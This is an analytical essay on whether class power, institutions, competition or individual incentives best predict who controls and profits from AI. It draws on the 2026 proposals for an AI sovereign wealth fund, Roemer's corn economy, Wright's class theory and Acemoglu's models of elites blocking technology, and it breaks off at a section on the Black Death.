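# Does class power predict how transformative technologies are governed and who gains from them?

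## What is to be predicted, and what makes a prediction useful

Social scientists disagree about what determines who controls a new technology and who gains from it. Some start from class, meaning a group's place in production and above all whether its members live from owning assets or from selling labor. Others put more weight on institutions, competition between firms, or individual incentives. Their disagreement bears on a question open in Washington since June 2026: will the American public come to own part of the country's leading AI companies, and would that give the public any say in what the companies do?

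Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the largest proposal on June 18. Under his bill, AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales would pay a one-time tax in stock, equal to half their shares, into a public fund. A seven-member board, appointed by the president with the Senate's consent, would vote the shares, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, his office promises a first yearly payment of more than $1,000 a person. (Five percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,030 each for 340 million people.) But the money would have to come out of the companies' dividends, and Sanders acknowledged to reporters that many AI firms make no profit yet.

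OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has discussed a much smaller plan to give the government 5 percent of its stock, worth about $42.6 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wants every leading American developer to put the same share into a fund like Alaska's, which pays residents a yearly dividend from oil wealth. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) described the talks in July as very preliminary. President Trump likes the general idea of a public stake. Sanders's bill had no cosponsors when he introduced it, Munis (2026) reported. In October, *Silicon Valley Socialism* (Cameron, 2026) still described an AI wealth fund as an idea under discussion.

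### Five outcomes

"How a technology is governed and who gains from it" is too coarse a thing to forecast. It covers at least five outcomes, which can move separately:

1. Which versions of the technology companies build. A software firm can sell hospitals a program that helps radiologists read scans, or one that reads the scans without them.
2. Who owns it: founders, outside shareholders, the state, or some mixture.
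3. What rules bind it, such as whether a government may hold back a new model.
4. Who can use it, and at what price.
5. How the income is divided between workers, owners and, through taxes or dividends, the public.

Sanders's bill would change both ownership and income. It would also affect the rules, since the board could use its votes to block company decisions. Dario Amodei, who runs OpenAI's rival Anthropic, has suggested that if AI permanently lowers the demand for labor, governments could fund a basic income by taxing the relevant companies or raising the tax on capital gains. That would redistribute income without changing ownership.

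A gain for the public on one outcome can cause a loss on another. *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026), which prefers other measures but does not reject the fund outright, warns that a government with a large stake in AI companies would have reasons to remove regulations and suppress competition. In the economic model of *An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income* (2025), a basic income is easier to fund when a few firms control the most advanced AI, because those firms earn large profits that a government can tax. Intense price competition reduces those profits. Cheap access for users therefore conflicts with a large public income from AI, at least in that model, and a forecaster who says that "the public" will win or lose has to specify which of the two she means.

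A transformative technology changes production and daily life across most of an economy, as steam power and electricity did. Many economists think AI may become one. A July 2026 statement, printed in full in Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026), says AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and far faster. Nearly 2,000 people had signed it by mid-July, including Paul Krugman on the left and Tyler Cowen on the right.

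For the division of income, economists use two measures. The labor share is the part of an economy's income that pays for work, and the capital share is the part that goes to the owners of assets. Take an economy before and after a new technology:

- Before: income is 100, of which 60 pays for work and 40 goes to owners. The labor share is 60 percent and the capital share 40 percent.
- After: income is 150, of which 75 pays for work and 75 goes to owners. Both shares are 50 percent.

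Workers in this economy earn a quarter more than they did, but their share of income has fallen by ten percentage points. Someone who predicted that "workers will lose out" and someone who predicted the opposite can therefore both claim to have been right. Income shares also leave out what people gain as buyers when goods become cheaper or better.

### Four accounts

According to the class account, the balance of power between classes is the main predictor of who controls a technology and who gains from it. Class power means the ability of a class to get outcomes in its interest against the resistance of another class. For the public stake, the account implies that the present owners will keep control of the AI companies, however much they concede in dividends, unless workers can force them to give it up.

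Institutional analysts focus on the lasting rules, formal and informal, that determine who may own, decide, vote and bargain. They expect countries with equally strong owners to treat the same technology differently if their rules differ. They would want to know how a bill passes the US Senate and what happens in other countries. In South Korea, for example, the prime minister has proposed linking a basic income to taxes on AI wealth, according to Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming*.

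On the competition account, who gains from a technology depends mainly on rivalry between firms. Companies adopt whatever cuts their costs because their rivals will, and the same rivalry then pushes prices down until buyers have much of the gain. *The AGI Windfall Mirage* applies this argument to artificial general intelligence, AI that could do most of the work people do. It rejects the belief, which it attributes to many heads of AI labs, that the first lab to build such AI will capture a sum close to the whole value of white-collar work, about $9 trillion a year in the United States. If the paper is right, a public stake of any size is worth less than its backers hope.

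The individual-incentive account starts from the separate decisions of founders, officials, employees and voters. It assumes that people do what benefits them personally, and that a group acts together only if its members have some reason not to leave the effort to others. Under Sanders's bill, a handful of companies would lose trillions while each resident would gain about $1,000 a year, so the companies have far more reason to fight over it than any one resident does. Most Americans polled in July said that AI firms should hand over half their stock (Tilo, 2026, *AI wealth fund proposal wins major support as corporate trust collapses*), but public opinion may not be enough to offset the companies' stronger incentive.

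The four accounts overlap, and few analysts hold only one. A class analyst can grant that Senate procedure matters, as long as she expects it to matter less than who holds power over whom.

### Who analyzes AI by class

Most academic writing on AI, even writing hostile to the industry, does not start from class. In *Tracing Class and Capitalism in Critical AI Research*, Ericson, Dobbe and Lindgren tried to measure how much critical AI research does. In June 2023 they searched Scopus, a large index of academic literature, for work that joined AI to terms such as "social justice", "feminism", "Marx" or "capitalism", and found 1,212 items. They discarded those that mentioned AI in passing or merely used it as a tool, and kept 300 papers in English whose full text they could get, about 2.6 million words. They then used software to sort the papers into six clusters by vocabulary. Two clusters,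 with 95 papers in total, centered on capital, labor, power and surveillance.

Most of the language of class analysis appears in those 95 papers. Words containing "Marx" appear 5.7 times per paper there and 1.9 times in the other 205, and words containing "capital" appear 22.9 times and 6.3 times. "Bias" and "gender" are less common in the 95 papers, where "bias" appears 3.1 times per paper, compared with 14.3 in the others, and "gender" 5.6 times, compared with 12.7. Both groups refer to race about equally often. The word "class" appears 1.2 times per paper in the 95 and 0.7 times in the others, but this is weak evidence because in machine learning a "class" is also a category that a program sorts things into. In a wider search of the social sciences and humanities, 330 of 49,254 items on AI (0.7 percent) mentioned Marx or capitalism in the title, abstract or keywords.

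These figures are rough. Many items in the wider search only use AI to study something else, and the data end in mid-2023. Ericson and his coauthors also admit that their search terms partly determined what they could find. Their remark that much of the class-centered work applies Marxist theory to AI from outside, and may lack empirical grounding, matters more for forecasting than any of the counts. A newer article on a related topic, *Sociology and the Politics of AI* (2026), examines whose interests AI serves by tracing shared ideas between people and organizations, but it explicitly does not try to demonstrate causes. Such work can be illuminating and still give a forecaster very little to base predictions on.

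The argument over the wealth fund has brought class analysis into the political press. Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) calls AI "a machine for shifting income and power from labor to capital" and holds that nationalizing it would do nothing to change that. It replies to Dustin Guastella, who had argued for Sanders's proposal. Jacobin's *Don't Just Nationalize AI. Democratize It* (2026) argues that public ownership can work if it is democratic enough to keep elites from holding on to control. *An AI-Funded Sovereign Wealth Fund Is Dangerous* concedes that the fund would halve the owners' potential wealth, but objects that it would teach Americans to root for companies that are going to crush the power of labor. These writers largely agree about who has power now, but that agreement alone has not led them to the same prediction about what would happen if the public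 held half the shares.

### When a prediction is useful

A way of analyzing technology is useful for prediction if it yields dated predictions that can fail, and if those predictions differ from those of rival approaches and come true more often. The philosopher Karl Popper made the possibility of failure central to science, and the psychologist Philip Tetlock scored experts' forecasts against events. Class analysis may have other merits, for example as moral criticism, which this standard does not measure.

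A prediction helps in choosing between accounts if it is discriminating, meaning that one account makes it and its rivals deny it. A prediction can have a date and still not meet this standard. For example, Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, told Guggenheim (2026) that AI will likely displace 10 percent of jobs within a decade. This can be tested once someone defines displacement, but a class analyst and a competition analyst could both accept it, so its coming true would favor neither account.

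A correct forecast is weak evidence for a theory if a rival theory gave the event nearly the same probability. Suppose a class analyst gives a 97 percent chance that Congress will not have enacted Sanders's tax by the end of 2028, and an institutional analyst gives 95 percent (both numbers are invented). If Congress has not enacted it by then, the odds in favor of the class account rise by a factor of 97/95, or about 1.02, so a reader who began with even odds between the two should hardly change their view. If the analysts had instead given 70 and 35 percent to some other event and it had happened, the factor would be 2, and the reader's odds would go from even to two to one. Counting correct forecasts is misleading for the same reason. Most bills fail, so anyone who always predicts failure can build a good record without understanding anything about power.

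No decision about the fund could disprove the forecast that "the powerful will benefit", which often passes for class analysis. Each outcome can be read as a benefit to the owners, and any one of those readings might be correct. If Congress rejects the fund, the owners have kept their shares. If OpenAI hands over its 5 percent, the owners may have gained protection; Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that the companies want insurance against regulation and Chinese competition. If the government takes the full 50 percent, the Trotskyist news site WSWS (2026) argues that a state holding half the shares would have an overriding interest in propping up their price.

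Repairing the class prediction means saying who the powerful are, which of the five outcomes is at stake, how to measure it and by when. Here the powerful are the companies' present shareholders, and the outcome is ownership, meaning control, measured by whether publicly owned shares carry enough votes to block a company's decisions. The class prediction is then that, through the end of 2030, governments that take shares in leading AI developers will get blocking votes only where organized workers have fought for them. The other accounts predict blocking votes under different conditions.

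| Account | Governments get blocking votes where | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Class | unions or workers' parties fought for them | they get such votes just as often where labor stayed out |
| Institutional | a legislature wrote the terms, and not a president or minister in private talks | the legal route makes no difference |
| Competition | the company has no close rival that could profit from the delay | companies in tight races give up such votes as readily as others |
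| Individual incentives | the officials who negotiate can use the votes for their own careers | officials with much to gain do not ask for them |

A single case could meet the conditions in two rows, for instance if a workers' party wins an election and then writes the terms in parliament. Testing the accounts against each other therefore requires cases that meet one row's condition but not another's. There are few leading AI developers, but other industries can supply some of these cases. Zuckerman notes that the Trump administration has already taken holdings in Intel, GlobalFoundries and US Steel. A forecaster could test all four rows on those companies first, provided she writes down her predictions before looking up the terms.

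## What class and class power mean

The prediction that governments get blocking votes only where organized workers fight for them requires a forecaster to tell workers from owners, but many people in the AI industry are both. An engineer at a leading laboratory may draw a salary and also hold shares worth more than her house. Karl Marx, Max Weber and Erik Olin Wright would each describe her class differently.

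### Marx, Weber and Wright

Marx defines a person's class by their relation to the means of production, which are the land, buildings, machines and materials needed to produce anything. Capitalists own these, while workers own little except their ability to work, which they have to sell. In a passage that the economist John Roemer quotes in *Analytical Marxism* (1986), Marx claims that once non-workers hold the means of production, the division of consumer goods "results automatically". If he is right, knowing who owns the means of production is enough to predict who will get the income.

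Weber, a German sociologist of the early twentieth century, put people in the same class if what they could sell in the market, whether land, money or a skill, gave them similar chances in life. He would therefore put a surgeon and a porter at the same hospital in different classes, while Marx would put them in the same class because both work for wages and own no part of the hospital.

Wright, an American sociologist, started from Marx and ran into trouble with the middle class. Managers sell their labor and take orders, as workers do, but they also run production and give orders, as capitalists do. His first answer was that managers are in both classes at once, and he called such positions "contradictory locations within class relations". By the mid-1980s he had changed his mind. Wright, in *A General Framework for the Analysis of Class Structure*, objects that his older idea rested on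 who commands whom, and that commanding people does not by itself mean having interests opposed to theirs. (Parents command small children.)

He replaced command with exploitation. In his sense, the rich exploit the poor if they are rich because the poor are poor and they get part of what the poor produce. People can exploit others through capital, scarce skills or high positions in an organization, so a manager can lose out to the shareholders and still gain at the expense of the people under him. Roemer reports that in Wright's data from Sweden and the United States, class consciousness correlated well with people's positions in this more complicated scheme. But this is evidence about attitudes, which may have little effect on who gains from a technology.

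The revision also brought Wright closer to Weber. He now defined classes by the assets people control, which affect what they can get in the market, but still not by the income they receive. A forecaster needs to keep the two separate, because if "owner" meant "person with a high income", the forecast that owners will have high incomes would be true by definition.

### A corn economy

Roemer invented a small economy in which one can check Marx's "automatically" with arithmetic. It has 1,000 people and two ways to grow corn:

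- Farm: three days' labor produce one unit of corn, with no seed.
- Factory: one day's labor and one unit of seed produce two units of corn, or one unit after replacing the seed.

Seed stays in the ground for a week, so each unit provides one day of work for one worker per week. Everyone wants to eat one unit of corn a week without running down their seed. After that they want free time, though they will take extra corn if it requires no extra work. The economy has 500 units of seed in total.

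If everyone owns half a unit of seed, each person plants it with half a day's work in the factory and harvests one unit. She eats that, then works a day and a half on the farm to replace the seed. Everyone works two days a week, and nobody works for anybody else.

Now give all the seed to five people, 100 units each. The other 995 can still live from the farm by working three days a week. To plant all their seed, the five need 100 days of labor each, and suppose they offer half a unit of corn a day. Each can then hire 50 people for two days. That makes 250 jobs, and the remaining 745 people, who work three days on the farm for the same unit of corn, would take a factory job for less. Their competition brings the wage down to one third of a unit a day, which is what a day on the farm yields. At that wage each owner harvests 200 units, puts back 100 as seed, pays out about 33 and keeps about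 67 without having worked at all. (In Roemer's own example the profit is 60, because he lets workers dislike the factory and hold out for 0.4 units a day.)

With much more seed, the same owners would make no profit. Suppose they have 700 units each, 3,500 in total. At a wage of one third, the 995 workers need three days each to earn their corn, so they supply 2,985 days of labor and 515 units of seed lie idle. An owner with idle seed gains by offering slightly more than a third, since each extra day of labor brings in one unit net, and his rivals have to match him. As the wage rises, people need fewer days to earn their corn, which leaves even more seed idle. The bidding stops at one unit a day, where profit is zero and the owners have to work one day a week, as everyone else does.

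| Total seed | Who owns it | Factory wage per day | Days the 995 work | Days the five work | Profit of each of the five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | everyone equally | nobody hires | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 500 | five people | 1/3 | 3 | 0 | about 67 |
| 3,500 | five people | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The five have seven times as much seed in the last row as in the middle one, and it brings them no income. So Marx's "automatically" is wrong, at least here: ownership yields an income only while the thing owned is scarce relative to the people who need it. (The factory also has to need workers, because otherwise idle seed would give no owner a reason to raise wages.)

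Roemer's test for exploitation, as Wright explains it, gives the same answer. The test is to imagine a group leaving with an equal share of all the assets, and to work out who would gain and who would lose. When seed is scarce, the 995 would leave with half a unit each and work two days a week instead of three, while the five would work two days instead of none. With 3,500 units of seed, leaving would not change anyone's working week.

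Owners in this economy can eliminate their own profit by saving. If the five owners plant all their profit, 500 units of seed become more than 3,800 after four harvests, which is more than the amount at which profit disappears. *The dynamics of inequalities and unequal exchange of labor* (Galanis, Veneziani and Yoshihara, 2018) proves more generally that with a fixed labor supply and unchanging technology, growth eventually makes capital so abundant that profit disappears. Profit can last if owners value the present more than the future, or if labor-saving technology keeps creating spare workers as fast as capital accumulates.

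The second of these exceptions matters for a class analysis of technology, but it is less secure than a theorem suggests. In an earlier paper, *Growth, Exploitation and Class Inequalities*, Galanis, Veneziani and Yoshihara (2016) concede that it depends on the "empirically questionable" assumption that technical progress never stops and in the long run reduces the use of labor to zero. When earlier critics attacked models related to the corn economy for leaving out growth, Roemer (1992), in *What Walrasian Marxism Can and Cannot Do*, answered that he had never proposed a theory of accumulation or technological change. That is a fair defense of a model, but it leaves forecasters without what they need most, a way to tell whether a given technology will make labor scarce or plentiful.

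### Class power, wealth, oligarchy and monopoly

Class power, the ability of one class to prevail over another, is different from unequal wealth. In the corn economy, the gap in wealth grew sevenfold while the owners lost all their leverage over pay. Unequal wealth can also exist where nobody has power over anybody. Galanis and colleagues point out that two people who work separately and never deal with each other may have very unequal wealth, but the richer one cannot use his wealth to get the other to work for him.

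Class power also does not require a monopoly. No owner in the corn economy can set the wage, because the workers could go to the other four. If 50 owners held the 500 units of seed, the wage would still be a third of a unit and total profit would still be about 333 units, so an antitrust authority would have no monopoly to break up. Economists in the tradition of Arthur Pigou and Joan Robinson use "exploitation" to mean that an employer pays less than a worker adds to output because competition is weak. By that definition nobody in the corn economy is exploited, because an extra day of labor would go to the farm and add exactly a third of a unit, which is the wage. The market power of one firm also often hurts other owners. A chipmaker without rivals can overcharge AI companies, which moves income from one group of shareholders to another without directly affecting workers.

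Oligarchy is rule by a few very rich people. *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy* (Krugman, 2026) describes it as the growing financial and political dominance of a small group of the extremely wealthy. Elsewhere, Krugman writes of "the .0002%", or one in 500,000. A steep tax on the largest fortunes could end an oligarchy, but if the shares in those fortunes then passed to a few million prosperous households, owners as a class might have as much power over wages as before.

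### Scarce workers and organized workers

*Working-Class Power, Capitalist-Class Interests, and Class Compromise* (Wright, 2000) distinguishes two sources of workers' power. Structural power comes from workers' place in the economy, for example when employers are short of workers or when a small group can stop an important industry. Associational power comes from organization, which includes unions and parties but also works councils, seats on company boards, and sometimes community groups. An AI researcher whom three laboratories want to hire has structural power even without belonging to a union. Hospital cleaners whom an employer could replace within a week need a union to have any power.

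When the corn economy has plenty of seed, the wage triples without anyone organizing, so that gain comes from structural power alone. When seed is scarce, workers would have to organize to raise the wage. Suppose all 995 refuse factory work for less than two thirds of a unit a day. Each owner would still make a profit of about 33 units, so the owners would rather pay this than leave their seed idle. But at that wage a worker earns the corn she needs in a day and a half, so 500 days of factory work provide only about 333 jobs, and each of the 662 people left on the farm could gain by offering to work for less. The individual-incentive account disputes whether a class can act together when its members can gain by undercutting one another.

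The two sources can also reinforce each other. Between about 1,000 and 3,000 units of seed, Roemer's assumptions do not determine a single wage. A wage of one third of a unit of corn a day is stable because people offer more labor than the seed can employ. A wage of one full unit is also stable because people stop working after a day, when they have earned the corn they want, and some of the seed lies idle. If a union raised the wage once, the increase could therefore last without further struggle. This depends on people wanting only one unit of corn, and real workers usually want more.

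### When strong unions help owners

Marxists and mainstream economists mostly agree that owners do worse when workers have more power. Marxists argue that profit comes at workers' expense, while mainstream economists think that unions make it harder to cut wages and dismiss people. Wright proposes that the relationship between workers' organization and owners' interests is shaped like a backward J. Owners do best when workers are unorganized, and they do worse as workers organize, up to a point. Beyond that, more organization helps owners, though they never do as well as they did when workers were unorganized.

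The upward part exists because employers have problems they cannot solve alone. A company that trains machinists may lose them to a competitor that spends its money on higher pay instead of training, so every company trains too few. In Wright's *Symbiotic Transformation* (2009), strong unions reduce this poaching by making jobs more secure and enforcing seniority rules. Unions that cover most of an economy can also hold wages down when labor is short and employers would otherwise bid them up. Inside the firm, Wright's main example is the German works council, an elected body that shares in decisions management would otherwise make alone. The council slows managers down, but it also takes responsibility for carrying out what it has agreed to.

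Unions do not provide these benefits from the start. Moderately strong workers can already do owners a lot of damage, whereas the benefits arrive only when unions can discipline both their own members and any employer who breaks the agreement. Wright describes three stages:

1. Workers are so weak that employers can defeat a strike at little cost. Workers give in, and employers concede nothing.
2. Workers can hurt employers, and neither side trusts the other. Both fight, with occasional truces.
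3. Both sides would do better by cooperating than by fighting, but each is tempted to cheat. Because they meet again every year, each can punish the other's cheating, and cooperation can last.

The claim that the curve is a backward J and not a U is harder to defend. *Working Class Power, Capitalist Class Interests, and Class Compromise* (Wright 1999), a draft of the later article, says that capitalists "would still prefer an atomized and disorganized working class". Wright derives this from his general view that capitalism rests on exploitation, and he offers no measurement to support it. Without that assumption, though, the curve would not explain why employers fight so hard to keep unions weak in places where they are already weak.

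The curve implies that workers with strong unions and secure jobs should accept new machines more readily than workers with middling unions, who have enough power to obstruct but too little security to take the risk. The conventional prediction is that the strongest unions would block the most, because power simply makes workers better at resisting. The curve also implies that employers should fight the first steps toward a union but become more willing to bargain over new technology once unions are strong.

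Wright cites two studies in support, both of 18 countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. Calmfors and Driffill found that between 1963 and 1985 economies did best where wage bargaining was highly centralized or highly decentralized, and worst in between. Hicks and Kenworthy found a similar pattern for union membership and growth in income per person from 1960 to 1989. Neither study measured profits or technology adoption, and Wright has to assume that conditions that favor growth also benefit owners.

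These findings also fit the individual-incentive account. Calmfors and Driffill took their idea from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a group does the most harm when it is strong enough to disrupt an economy but too small to bear much of the damage itself. A union covering a tenth of the workforce can push up prices for the other nine tenths, while one that covers nearly everyone mostly raises prices for its own members. Because this argument doesn't depend on exploitation, the curve can be right without favoring the class account over the individual-incentive account.

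Wright's prediction is also hard to test because workers' power has no natural unit, as he admits, and he does not say where the curve's low point lies. If a country has strong unions and poor results for owners, a defender of the prediction can say that the country is still on the downward part of the curve. To test the prediction, a forecaster has to choose a measure of workers' power, such as the share of workers under union contracts, and fix the low point before looking at the results.

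### Four hard cases

Suppose the AI engineer earns $500,000 a year and holds $2 million in her laboratory's stock (the figures are invented). New software lets the laboratory cut engineers' pay by 10 percent and raises its share price by 10 percent. She loses $50,000 a year and gains $200,000 once, so she is ahead for four years and behind after that. Marx would call her a worker, because most of her income is pay and her small stake gives her no control. For Weber, her skill puts her in a much better market position than most employees. Wright, in his later work, would add that part of her salary is a rent, meaning pay above what it cost her to acquire the skill, and that she has an interest in keeping the skill scarce. Wright's analysis is more useful than Marx's for predicting how she will react to AI that writes code.

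A nurse with a pension owns shares through her fund, but the fund's managers vote them. While she works, her wages matter far more to her than her dividends. When she retires, she may live entirely off assets without gaining control over any company. Wright's simple definition correctly excludes her from the capitalist class because it requires a capitalist to both own and control capital. A definition based only on sources of income would move her into the owning class when she retired. A forecast about who controls AI should count her as a worker both before and after she retires, but a forecast about the capital share should count her fund's returns as capital income.

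Control and income separate in a different way when a nonprofit appoints the board of an AI laboratory while investors hold most of the shares and pay for its data centers. Nobody at the nonprofit gets rich from the profits. In his later work, Wright looks for effective control over productive assets, which cannot be determined from the charter alone. It would become clear only in a conflict, such as one over a profitable model that the nonprofit wants to hold back. If the board gives way when the investors threaten to stop paying, the investors had effective control all along, regardless of the charter. It would be evidence for the institutional account if the board held out and survived.

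A state-owned developer has no private shareholders, but Marx and Engels expected exploitation to end only if workers also controlled what the public owned. If officials control it instead, they could be an exploiting class themselves, even on modest salaries, since Wright counts high positions in an organization as a productive asset. Jacobin's contributors could agree about who has power now but disagree about nationalizing AI, perhaps partly because "public ownership" doesn't specify who can appoint and dismiss the managers, and they had different arrangements in mind.

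### Krugman's objection

In October 2026 Krugman partly accepted the class argument about AI. He expects AI to lower the demand for labor, because data centers use vast amounts of capital and employ very few people, and he thinks a "crude Marxist" who objects to the resulting shift of income from labor to capital has a point. But he calls a two-class model "much too simplistic", since neither workers nor capitalists are all alike. He thinks the differences among capitalists make a fall in labor's share of income worse, because the shift toward capital also adds to the dominance of the extremely rich.

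Wright's 2000 model has no middle class and no workers who own stock, and he himself calls it unrealistic. He defends the model as a way to isolate how workers' power affects owners' interests. For other questions, he divides the classes more finely.

A class theorist could also use Krugman's own history to defend the two-class model against him. Krugman dates the big rise in inequality among earners to 1980 to 2000 and thinks it has had limited relevance since, while for the past 25 years the economy has increasingly rewarded wealth over work. If so, the differences among workers that the model ignores explain less of the recent rise in inequality than of the earlier one, and the model should fit 2026 better than it fitted 1990.

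That reply works well for the question of how income divides between labor and capital. It helps less with questions of ownership and rules, because owners may be on opposite sides. Krugman argues that spending on AI is crowding out investment in housing construction and manufacturing, so builders and manufacturers can lose from the same boom that enriches AI shareholders. Sanders's tax would take stock only from AI companies. Other owners might help fight it because they fear their own shares would be next, or they might welcome it because it would weaken a rival for capital. A class theorist who wants to predict which they will do can't rely on just two classes and has to divide the owners into groups in advance.

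## Institutions as the explanation

Even if a class theorist divided owners into groups, an institutional analyst would want to know which groups can vote, sue or sit in parliament. In *The Rise and Decline of General Laws of Capitalism*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2015) argue that no law derived from capital ownership can hold everywhere, because technology and institutions keep changing and alter the wages and profits it describes. They think Marx's predictions failed for this reason, and they expect a law that the French economist Thomas Piketty proposed in 2014 to fail for the same reason.

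### A law about interest and growth

Piketty compares the rate of return on capital, r, with the economy's growth rate, g. If r is 5 percent and g is 1 percent, a family that reinvests all its returns will be 4.3 times as rich after 30 years, while the economy will have grown by about a third. Piketty concludes that inequality tends to rise whenever r is greater than g.

Acemoglu and Robinson tested this on up to 28 countries, with some data going back to the 1870s. They looked at whether the richest 1 percent got a larger share of a country's income when the gap between r and g was unusually wide there, after removing whatever affected all countries in the same year. They measured the gap in three ways:

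- They assumed the same r everywhere, so that only growth differed.
- They took the interest on long-term government bonds, minus inflation and growth.
- They estimated the return on a country's whole capital stock and subtracted growth.

If Piketty is right, a wider gap should go with a larger top share. In the annual data, the first two measures gave the opposite result, though only weakly for the first. With bond interest, a gap one percentage point wider went with a top share about 0.07 points smaller. Results for the third measure were sometimes positive but never clearly different from zero. There was no clear relationship over periods of 10 or 20 years either.

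This is modest evidence against Piketty. It consists of correlations, and the data on r begin after the Second World War, so they leave out the wars and crashes that destroyed many fortunes. Acemoglu and Robinson think a higher r probably increases inequality, but less than other forces do. The test also has no measure of bargaining power, so it doesn't count against the class account. A class theorist could welcome the result, since the owners in Roemer's corn economy didn't get richer automatically either.

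### Sweden and South Africa

Acemoglu and Robinson's comparison of Sweden and South Africa bears more directly on class. In both countries, the top 1 percent's share of income fell for most of the twentieth century and began to rise again in the 1980s or later. That figure alone does not capture the different effects of social democracy and apartheid. In South Africa, a 1913 law reserved 93 percent of the land for the white economy, and by the 1920s other rules kept black workers out of nearly all skilled jobs. White income per person rose from about 11 times black income in 1911 to about 14 times in 1970. In Sweden, overall household inequality fell along with the top share, at least between 1965 and 1980.

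Acemoglu and Robinson explain such differences by distinguishing de jure power, which comes from law, from de facto power, which comes from money, organization or force. Together, the two kinds of power determine the economic rules, such as who may own land or join a union. The rules affect incomes, and incomes affect who has de facto power in the next period.

South African law gave white workers the vote and eventually took it from the black people who had it. White workers, farmers and mine owners formed a coalition at the expense of black South Africans and of white industrialists, who had to pay high wages for white labor. Those wages reduced profits, which is one reason the top share fell. In Sweden, businessmen and unskilled workers formed a coalition against skilled workers and the middle class. Exporters liked central wage bargaining because it kept pay rises in trades sheltered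 from foreign competition, such as construction, from pushing up their own costs.

Neither coalition set workers against owners in the way a two-class theory predicts. The rule on who could vote helps explain why white miners sided with mine owners rather than with black miners. The order of events fits the class account better, though. The gap between white and black pay began to narrow in the 1970s, when black workers organized protests and won recognition for their unions, about two decades before they could vote. In Sweden, strikes and unrest came before the voting reforms of 1909 and 1918, and union membership then grew from about 10 percent of the labor force during the First World War to over 50 percent by 1940.

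### Why an elite may block a useful technology

Acemoglu (2025), in *Nobel Lecture*, models the argument with two groups, a rich elite and everyone else, where the elite holds political power. On a graph with the elite's income on one axis and everyone else's on the other, the frontier is the line through the best combinations the society can reach.

A society moves along the frontier when one group gains at the other's expense, for example because unions get weaker or companies invest in machines that replace workers rather than help them. The frontier shifts outward when new technology or better rules increase what the society can produce. It shifts inward when monopoly or forced labor discourages people from working and investing.

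An elite can also take so much that it makes itself poorer. In the lecture's formal version, workers put in less effort the more of their pay the elite takes. If the burden of effort on a worker rises with the square of that effort, the elite does best by taking half of the pay, and taking more leaves both groups worse off. The elite may still take more if no law or parliament can hold it to a limit, and workers will expect this and put in less effort.

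The following incomes are invented, but the points have the same letters as in the lecture:

| Point | Elite | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| C: old technology | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| B: new technology, elite can't tax the gains | 40 | 80 | 120 |
| A: new technology, elite taxes the gains | 70 | 50 | 120 |

Suppose first that the elite cannot effectively tax the gains. The new technology would let outsiders compete with businesses the elite owns, and the elite would fall from 60 to 40, so it blocks the technology. Everyone else would gain 60 and could pay the elite 25 and still be 35 ahead, but there is no way to collect and deliver the payment. Acemoglu calls an elite in this position "economic losers".

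Now suppose the elite can tax the gains and get 70. It may still block the technology, because newly rich outsiders or discontented workers might remove it from power. In the model, the elite gets 70 in the first year. After that it either keeps power forever and goes on getting 70 a year, or loses power, with probability p, and gets 40 a year. Let p be one half, and let the elite value each year's income at 90 percent of the previous year's, so that 70 a year forever is worth 70/(1 − 0.9) = 700. The elite then compares two sums:

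- Block: 60/(1 − 0.9) = 600.
- Allow: 70 + 0.9 × (½ × 700 + ½ × 400) = 565.

In this model, the elite blocks a technology that would raise the society's income by half, because the elite could lose power and become a "political loser". If the risk of losing power were below about 37 percent, it would allow the technology. In general, the elite blocks if the weight it gives to next year's income is greater than (A − C)/(p × (A − B)), where A is its income with the technology while in power, B is its income after losing power, C is its income without the technology, and p is the risk of losing power. When p is one half, that threshold is two thirds. An elite that gave next year's income less weight would take the 70 now and accept the risk, so far-sighted rulers in this model are more likely than short-sighted ones to block new technology.

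Acemoglu's historical examples are the Russian and Habsburg empires, whose rulers resisted railways and factories in the nineteenth century because they feared unrest. Friedrich von Gentz, a leading Habsburg official, did not want the masses to become well-off and independent, and asked, "How could we otherwise rule over them?" His remark fits the political explanation better than the economic one, though one official's words can't establish why two empires industrialized late.

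The elite in this model is a class, and in the formal version it consists of the owners of capital. But their power alone doesn't predict what they will do. An elite that is sure of keeping power and can tax the gains will welcome a technology that an equally rich but insecure elite will block.

### The vote as a promise

Acemoglu uses similar reasoning to explain why elites sometimes give up power peacefully. Suppose the elite is at point A, and a wave of strikes threatens to become a revolution that would leave the elite with an income of 10. The elite could offer to stop taxing everyone else and move to B, where it gets 40. But the strikers have no reason to believe the offer, because they can't stay in the streets forever and the elite can bring the tax back once they go home.

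Giving them the vote makes the offer credible, because the elite can no longer restore the tax on its own. The elite ends up with 40, which is worse than 70 but much better than 10. Sweden fits this account well. According to a political scientist whom Acemoglu and Robinson quote, the Conservative Party and the upper classes saw the labor protests of November 1918 as a revolutionary threat, and parliament passed its democratic reform soon afterward.

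A class theorist can use the same case to argue that institutions only record which class has won. Swedish workers got the vote because they frightened the people who already had it. But the vote was worth more to the strikers than a promise from the elite, because a law can outlast the mobilization that produced it.

The two views therefore differ about what happens when the balance of power shifts and the law stays the same. Britain offers some evidence that the law matters. The Reform Act of 1867 gave many working men the vote, and in 1875 Parliament abolished the laws that had let employers use the courts to make workers obey. But British unions were also growing in those years, so the case doesn't isolate the effect of the vote. Acemoglu also concedes that landowners in a democracy can use money and organization to counteract everyone else's votes. A better test would be a shock that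 hit many places at once, some differing in their laws and others in how their classes were organized.

### After the Black Death

The plague that reached Europe in the late 1340s killed perhaps a third to a half of the population and made labor scarce everywhere. Under serfdom, peasants owed their lord labor and could not leave without permission. By 1500, serfdom had nearly disappeared in western Europe, but east of the Elbe, in Brandenburg, Pomerania, East Prussia and Poland, lords were imposing it on peasants who had been among the freest in Europe.

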